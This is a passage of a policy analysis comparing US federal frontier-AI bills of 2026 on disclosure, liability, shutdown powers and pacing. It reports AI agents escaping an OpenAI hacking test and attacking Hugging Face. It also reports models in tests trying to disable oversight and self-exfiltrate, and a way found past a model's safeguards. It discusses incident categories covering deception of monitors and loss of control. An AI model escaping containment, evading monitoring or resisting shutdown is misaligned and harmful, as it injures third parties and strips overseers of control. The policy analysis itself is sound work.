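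The order did not let officials block a model, and it did not require companies to publish anything. Its main reporting threshold was higher than the amount of computation used to train any model then known to the public. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and the reporting requirement ended after about a year.

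Supporters of disclosure can argue from this episode that companies could tolerate a reporting duty, since frontier AI development continued rapidly while it was in force. They can also argue that a lasting requirement needs a statute, because a president can quickly abolish a duty that a predecessor created.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required disclosure and audits from large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

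Much of the 269-page draft dealt with other subjects. It would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, required disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Lori Trahan's office, explains that the draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The draft's breadth gave many groups something to object to. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from organisations representing industry, civil society and labour, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its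 effect on state laws.

On 23 July the same six members introduced a revised version of the draft's part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a product of the broader framework. The bill did not include the draft's provisions on layoffs or research.

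The sponsors also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called these the draft's best-thought-out provision. It pointed out that the July bill would let any member of the public, including a company's own employee, report an incident confidentially to the government, but would not stop the company from dismissing the employee for it. Obernolte had separately sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would fill the gap if Congress passed both.

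### Who has to do what

The July bill has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives counts money over the preceding 36 months and includes the company's affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
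| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

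Between the June draft and the July bill, the sponsors extended the ordinary duties to more companies but limited the strictest review to a handful of very large ones. For example, suppose a start-up has $400 million in annual revenue, has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would not have counted as a large developer under the June draft, but it would under the July bill, and would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) sets out, but would not need one under the July bill.

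In this bill, a safety framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The company must state the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights from theft. It must also follow the plan. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

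The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute substantially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. This definition would not cover a hiring program that rejected a million qualified applicants, which is the kind of harm the sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had in mind.

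**Audits.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) used a single review to check both whether a company kept its promises and whether those promises were good enough. The July bill separates the two questions. An annual compliance audit by any competent and financially independent firm checks whether the company kept its promises. For the largest developers, a federally licensed verifier also examines whether the promises were good enough.

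1. The developer hires the verifier and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate a gentler report.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the correction is adequate.
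4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The developer pays the firm that judges it, as companies do in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company, which collapsed in 2001. The drafters tried to counter the resulting pressure to be lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give a cautious verifier a reason to document any faults it found.

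Other provisions weaken that incentive. The bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the risk of losing their licence is the main check on them. Only a few companies would be in the top tier, so a verifier might depend on one or two clients, and an official might hesitate to close one of the few firms able to do the work. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there are enough independent verifiers.

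**Incident reports.** Developers would have to report four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. A developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

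Companies that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or $36 million a day, so a single continuing violation would cost it less than 3% of revenue. That fine alone might not persuade a company of that size to delay a profitable model. However, several violations would multiply the fine, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue as well.

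### What a line at 10^26 catches

All these duties depend on whether training a model takes 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which companies trained many models in 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. Reaching 10^26 would take 25,000 of them nearly four months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour.

For a standard language model, a common approximation of the training compute *C* is

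*C ≈ 6 × N × D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active at each step and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24. Both fall below the line.

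The table applies 10^26 together with the June draft's $500 million revenue test.

| Developer and model | Training operations | Revenue above $500 million? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Above 10^26, by outside estimates | Yes | Covered as a large developer |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Model not covered |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not published | Model not covered |
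| Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Yes | Models not covered |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not published | No; it has no product | Never a large developer, whatever it trains |

The strongest evidence against the threshold comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic has ever trained a model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer under the July bill, and its revenue and spending almost certainly make it a very large one. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so several of the most capable models on sale in 2026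 would have been exempt from both.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. An outsider therefore cannot reliably tell which models a compute threshold covers. The July bill would not help much, because it does not include training compute in what a company must publish about a new model. Beyer and Eshoo had included it in 2023.

The problem will probably get worse. If developers need a third as many operations each year to reach a given level of ability, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026. The Under Secretary would have to consider such gains when reviewing the thresholds every two years, but could only raise them. This limit reassures small companies that the law will not spread to them, but it also prevents the Under Secretary from lowering the thresholds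 to keep up with better training methods.

The bill considers spending only after a company has crossed the compute threshold, although Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised it for tying coverage to substantial investment. A developer could spend $20 billion on models that each stayed just below 10^26 and have no obligations under the bill. Because the large tier requires both revenue and spending, Safe Superintelligence, which raised about $3 billion to pursue superintelligence without first selling products, would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. A better test might use spending or measured ability as an alternative to compute, though an ability test would need agreed measurements, which supporters of disclosure believe do not exist yet.

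### Transparency without a pass mark

In a September 2026 letter published by ARI, a coalition argued that transparency would keep falling short unless Congress paired it with binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The July bill only partly meets this demand, since each company would choose its own danger thresholds within the federal minimum requirements. A company that promised less could pass its compliance audit more easily, so companies would have a reason to cut their promises before an audit.

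Licensed verifiers would apply a broader but loose test. They would accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expects a model to produce $500 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that bet, especially if the company's customers received the benefits while everyone shared the risk. The bill does not settle who estimates the benefits, and the developer has both the best information about them and an interest in selling the model.

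Despite some concerns about the June draft, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Some other safety advocates thought the bill too weak. Supporters of disclosure can reply to the coalition that a good standard requires evidence that officials do not yet have. A test that Congress wrote into law could become too easy within a year, and companies would keep passing it while more dangerous abilities went unexamined.

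This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and California has required them of large developers since January 2026. A federal law would therefore add less new information than it once would have. It would mainly add audits and fines, which would show whether the published plans are true.

Evidence also has to be comparable before anyone can base a standard on it. If one company tests whether its model helps beginners grow a virus, and another gives its model a biology exam, officials learn little about which model is more dangerous. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements to make companies run similar tests, and could tighten those requirements every year. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes this rulemaking power as narrow, and a company could challenge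 a rule in court if it limited risk instead of describing how to manage it. The Under Secretary would also report to Congress each year from 2028, but the report would only have to include anonymous, aggregated information about incidents and need not propose a standard.

### Trahan's revision

Some of the bill's sponsors soon wanted more than disclosure. When it was introduced, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, noted that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The July bill would have required a report on any loss of control, but it had much less to prevent one. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought in August to add language on containing models and to get the bill a September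 markup. He was responding to cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 16 September, ten members of Congress from both parties, including Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, urged House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots". Their letter, included in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) from Trahan's office, asked for laws to strengthen oversight, security and transparency.

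Trahan, without Obernolte, released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to the announcement Targeted News Service carried. The revision makes four main changes.

- *Evaluator access.* Evaluators would have guaranteed access. The July bill had given licensed verifiers broad access, but only at the very large developers.
- *Near misses.* Companies would report these as well as completed incidents. A model that tried to break out of its test environment and failed might not have counted as an incident in July, although its developer's competitors could learn from the attempt.
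- *Corrective orders.* The regulator could order a company to fix a problem. The July bill made the largest developers explain how they would respond to a verifier's recommendations, but did not expressly require them to carry those recommendations out.
- *A new office.* The Commerce Department would gain an office to run the system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* had complained that the July bill established its regulator in a single line of the definitions, then gave that official a long list of rules to write.

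Hashim and colleagues still judged the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals before Congress in December, since it would set no binding federal safety standards. Corrective orders can fill some of that gap, because an official can require one company to fix a problem without first writing a rule for all companies. This suits AI, whose dangerous behaviours nobody can list in advance. But a company might not learn what the regulator considered unsafe until it received an order, and officials would have to make the safety judgements that disclosure was meant to postpone, one case at a time.

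## The case for making companies pay for harm

Supporters of liability would let developers, rather than officials, judge whether their models are safe, and make them pay for the harm if they are wrong. A company that expects to pay for damage has reason to prevent it, and it usually knows its own model better than any official does. Congress could rely on existing courts instead of creating an agency, and would not need to choose a compute threshold. Developers whose models harmed nobody would owe nothing.

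If the law holds only the people who misuse AI responsible, developers have less reason to take care. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) imagined AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to investigate each case at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, still opposes relying on lawsuits to govern frontier AI and has proposed an alternative. He also notes that tort law, the mostly state-made law that lets people sue over wrongful injury, almost certainly covers some AI harms already. The federal bills would mainly change who can win such a case.

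### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

An AI agent could break into a hospital's computers and do $20 million of damage, perhaps because a customer told it to or because it escaped the developer's own test environment. OpenAI agents carried out this kind of attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

Under a negligence rule, the hospital has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If *B* is the cost, *p* the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* the loss, leaving the precaution out is careless when

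*B < p × L*.

Suppose better isolation of the test network costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of a break-in from 3% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by 2% × $20 million, or $400,000, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the isolation cost $500,000, skipping it would be reasonable, and the hospital would bear its own loss.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. It still buys the $300,000 isolation, because that saves $400,000 in expected damages. But it also pays for the remaining 1% risk, an expected $200,000 per test, which gives it a reason to run fewer dangerous tests or look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. The drawback is that it pays for some accidents it could not reasonably have prevented. American product liability law is only partly strict, because the victim must usually show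 that the product was defective.

A safe harbour, by contrast, protects a company from certain claims if it meets set conditions. If the developer qualified for one that covered customers' misuse, the hospital could not recover damages from the developer, even with good proof of carelessness. The hospital would have to pursue the customer, who might be abroad or bankrupt.

### The Section 230 bill

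In 2023 it was unclear whether Section 230, which protects online services from liability for users' posts, also covered what a chatbot writes. Hawley and Blumenthal's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), introduced in the Senate that June, would have removed the protection from any claim or criminal charge whose underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. The bill created no new right to sue, so a parent would still have needed to show that the company had broken some other law. It would also have done little for the hospital, because Section 230 concerns liability for other people's speech and the hospital's claim would be over a break-in.

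Ten organisations, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, opposed the bill in a letter that R Street Institute (2023) published on 11 December. They argued that its definition of generative AI was broad enough to include autocomplete, and that the bill could apply even if the AI had not contributed to the unlawful part of a post. A social network that suggested words to its users might therefore have become liable for everything they wrote. And because the bill removed protection only from services, a user who tricked a chatbot into libelling someone might have been free to repost the libel while the chatbot's maker was sued. The organisations also noted that Section 230's authors thought it did not cover generative AI, in which case the main gap the bill was meant to close did not exist.

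Two days later Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill at once by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it. Cruz objected that no committee had considered the bill and preferred reforming Section 230 to removing its protection outright, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which is hostile to the bill, quotes the exchange at length. Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured letting people sue big technology companies. Cruz replied that he still did, but only for specific harmful conduct, such as harm to children. He said that "unleashing trial lawyers" on AI in general would endanger the American lead over China.

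Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, where the bill had been since June. LegiScan's *US SB1993* (2023) records no action on the bill after its referral to the committee. His procedural complaint was still fair, because a markup can fix the kind of faults the letter described.

### AI systems as products

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, goes further by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and that he saw no reason to treat AI differently. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD)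 Act*, accuses AI companies of putting speed to market ahead of safety and cites the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let a person or business hold an AI developer liable by proving that it designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about the system. They could also do so by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care. This strict liability would extend to foreseeable misuse. The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a system's hacking ability was not part of its design because nobody had intended it.

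If a customer had ordered the break-in, the hospital would have a promising case. It could claim for financial loss and damage to its reputation, which product law often excludes when nothing physical has broken. It would have more trouble if the agent had escaped from a test. Strict liability under the bill depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and a developer has not yet sold or distributed a model it is still testing. The hospital could argue that the testing was careless, but the bill's rule for proving a defective design also refers to the time of sale or distribution. The drafters evidently had chatbots on the market in mind. The hospital could fall back on state law, because the bill overrides only conflicting state laws and lets states adopt stronger protections.

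The bill has no size threshold, and its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that helps with predictions or decisions. This breadth does less damage than it would in a licensing law, since nobody owes anything until someone is hurt. But a two-person start-up would face the same claims as OpenAI. The National Law Review also raised a concern about fairness, because people could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

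In October 2025, Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* judged that the Trump administration was unlikely to approve of the bill, since the administration's AI Action Plan warned against theories of liability that burden innovation. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's tracker still listed both the bill and Lummis's RISE Act as introduced.

### Protection in return for openness

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would make AI developers immune from lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card would describe the training data, test results and known limits. The model specification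 would set out the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, correctly says that the bill does not give developers blanket immunity. The immunity would not protect the developer in the hospital's case, and it does not cover recklessness. But it does cover ordinary negligence, because the bill defines an error partly as a false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. If a program missed a tumour on a scan and a radiologist had checked the result as carefully as anyone could, the patient would have no claim against the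 radiologist, who did nothing wrong, or against the developer, even if it had been negligent.

### Ball's certification proposal

Ball's proposal would protect developers from more lawsuits than Scherer's, but would require more of them in return. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Under Scherer's certification scheme, victims could still have sued for ordinary negligence.

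If private bodies compete, developers could pick the most lenient one. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a lax body's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose protection at once. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. It would punish careful companies along with careless ones, so officials might hesitate to use it.

Ball argues against lawsuits over misuse by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used its lines. He also imagines someone selling spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should answer for everything the drinkers ever do. The telephone comparison has limits because an AI agent, unlike a phone line that carries a swindler's words, may choose the target and write the attack code, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself notes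 that many of the industries protected from such lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

He and the supporters of liability agree that a developer should be liable when its agent escapes from a test, regardless of certification. They disagree about cases where a customer told the agent what to do.

| Rule | A customer orders the break-in | The agent escapes the developer's test |
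|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer pays if its safeguards were careless | Developer pays if its containment was careless |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer pays if it was careless, or if the model was defective and the misuse foreseeable | Uncertain, because the bill judges defects at the time of sale or distribution |
| RISE Act | No change to existing law | No change to existing law |
| Ball's certification | Certified developer usually protected | Existing law applies |

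The proposal also depends on the threat of lawsuits, which certification would remove. A developer that expects few successful lawsuits gains little from joining, so a law like the AI LEAD Act would make certification more attractive by making lawsuits more likely to succeed.

### Damage too large to pay for

Any liability rule, including Scherer's scheme, deters too little when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and a precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $500 million (1% of $50 billion) to the developer, which cannot lose more than it owns. If the precaution costs $2 billion, a developer that considers only its own finances will not take it.

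The usual reply is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, so the developer pays for some of the risk every year. The United States already requires this of nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a total of about $16 billion. The act also caps their liability at that total, which leaves the public to bear any damage above it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested another remedy in 2024. When a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he argued, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked.

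Insurers set prices using records of past losses, and the record for frontier AI is short. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care centres unable to afford or find insurance. If Congress required insurance that no insurer would sell, the requirement would work as a ban. None of the three bills requires insurance. The AI LEAD Act lets a victim claim from the business that deployed a system if its developer is insolvent, but that business will often have less money than the developer had.

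### Proof and delay

The hospital may not be able to tell whose model attacked it. The intruder could have used several, and the best evidence would be in the developer's logs. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, without proof of exactly what went wrong. Courts have long done this with simpler products. In 1944 California's highest court upheld an award to a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, though she could not show what was wrong with it. The inference is harder to draw for an AI agent, because everyone knows that sound bottles do not explode but there is much less experience of what a sound agent does. The inference also would not identify the developer. Compulsory incident reports could help with that, if victims could obtain them.

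Lawsuits also come after the damage, but supporters answer that companies change their behaviour long before any trial if they expect to be sued, as the arithmetic of the test network suggests. This works best when a company can predict what a court will demand. Ball doubts that developers could, because most tort cases are settled or dismissed and so set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He says only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% in the federal vaccine injury compensation programme.

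The AI LEAD Act would let judges award damages and also issue orders, which might stop a dangerous product from hurting more people. But a claimant could sue a developer over its system only after suffering harm, so an order could not prevent the first injury. The threat of paying damages may be enough to deter accidents that a company could survive and a court could trace. The SAFE AI Act combines liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties with government testing.

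## The case for powers to stop, slow or own AI companies

A court can make a developer pay for a break-in, but it cannot remove an escaped agent from other companies' computers. A report could come too late, because the FRONTIER Act would usually give a developer 72 hours to report that it had lost control of a model, and an agent can attack other machines within minutes. Requiring a licence to release a model would not stop one from escaping before its developer applies. Some members of Congress therefore want officials to be able to halt a model, and a few would also limit how fast companies make their models more capable.

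Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A company can least be relied on to do this voluntarily when the model is most valuable.

The case for public ownership starts from the fear that a few companies will become too powerful. Safer models do not remove that danger, because a model that always obeys its owner gives the owner more power than an unreliable one would. Audits and licences do not remove it either, because they leave the same people in charge.

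Regulators in other industries can already stop dangerous work. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, though no accident had happened. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department had to use export controls to restrict Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reported. The department lifted the controls later that month.

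### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had been prompting the models to attempt complex attacks to measure their hacking ability. The models broke out of the controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers took the attack as evidence that voluntary commitments were not enough.

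The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend a particular account. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The agency would have to consider a graduated system, in which a company might first slow a model down, disable one ability or switch customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network that relies on the model.

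A company would have these duties if it earned at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The agency could broaden or narrow the definition every year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment of the model's abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and loss of control, even if no one is harmed.

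If the Secretary orders a model offline on a Monday morning, the company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell its users. It has until Wednesday morning to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off while it waits. If it asks at the deadline and gets no reply by the following Monday, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, all of it from that model, would lose about $250 million in revenue during the week. Defying the order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, more than half of OpenAI's average daily revenue that year.

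The power is narrower than its supporters suggest, because an official could give an order only after an incident. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, evidence of a credible risk matters only to the graduated system that companies might have to maintain.

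| Event | Could Homeland Security order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
| A model on sale attacks a port's computers unprompted and causes $150 million of damage | Yes |
| A model on sale hides its actions from a monitor and harms nobody | Yes, because concealment is enough |
| A model escapes from its developer's own test and hacks another company | Unclear, because the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing" |
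| Researchers find a way past a model's safeguards before criminals do | Probably not, because no incident has occurred |
| Criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers | Not usefully, because the developer cannot switch off copies it does not run |

The third and fourth rows matter because they resemble the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) names both and states that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". A court might decide that OpenAI's test stopped being structured once the agent reached Hugging Face. But the bill also applies only to technology that a company makes available to others, and one of the two models was unreleased. Changing a few words in markup could fix both problems.

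A shutdown also has to work on a model that resists it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in support of the bill that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Cutting the power to a company's own machines does not stop a copy already on an outside server. The bill's provisions on concealment and interference are among its most useful because they could let officials act while the company still controls every copy.

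Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (account reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Two months later, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

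Voters also appear to support a shutdown requirement. The sponsors cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll result concerns the companies' duty to build in that ability, the less contentious half of the bill. Voters who support that duty may disagree about whether a Cabinet secretary should control shutdowns.

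The amount of harm needed to justify a halt was in dispute that autumn. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reported that it would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages were at stake. Its threshold for deaths was five times the Kill Switch Act's, and its threshold for damages was ten times as high. The draft would also in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised a revision. A high threshold protects companies from orders over minor faults and does little harm if officials may act on a forecast of 50 deaths, but it does a great deal of harm if they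 have to wait until the deaths occur.

### The SAFE AI Act

Sara Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy tried to help officials find out about dangerous models earlier. Their SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues judged the discussion draft of 2 December 2026 the strongest of the three main proposals then before Congress.

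Other regulators already station inspectors inside the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power stations since the late 1970s, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Inspectors on site can still miss a great deal. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost about $6 billion on a position that the dozens of federal examiners working inside the bank had not understood. Evaluators at an AI company would have a harder job, because the company's own researchers are often unsure what a new model can do.

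The draft would also let the Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. In an outline released by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described this as a targeted power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Under that description, officials could act before any harm occurred, as the nuclear regulator did at Peach Bottom. But they would be relying on a prediction, and a company that lost a week's revenue to a false alarm would have a legitimate complaint.

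The draft goes further than any earlier bill on the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Many supporters call this "pacing", which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define as controlling when developers in a country or the world reach a given level of capability. They argue that the United States could begin with domestic rules and later extend them by international agreement, though they call their proposals tentative.

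Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a limit on it would only partly limit what models can do. If CAISI let a company double the computing power it used for training each year, while better methods tripled what the company got from each operation, the effective increase in computing power would be sixfold. A limit on capability avoids this problem, but a company can learn what a model can do only by training it. CAISI would probably have to require tests at intervals during training, and require the company to stop training if the results rose too fast.

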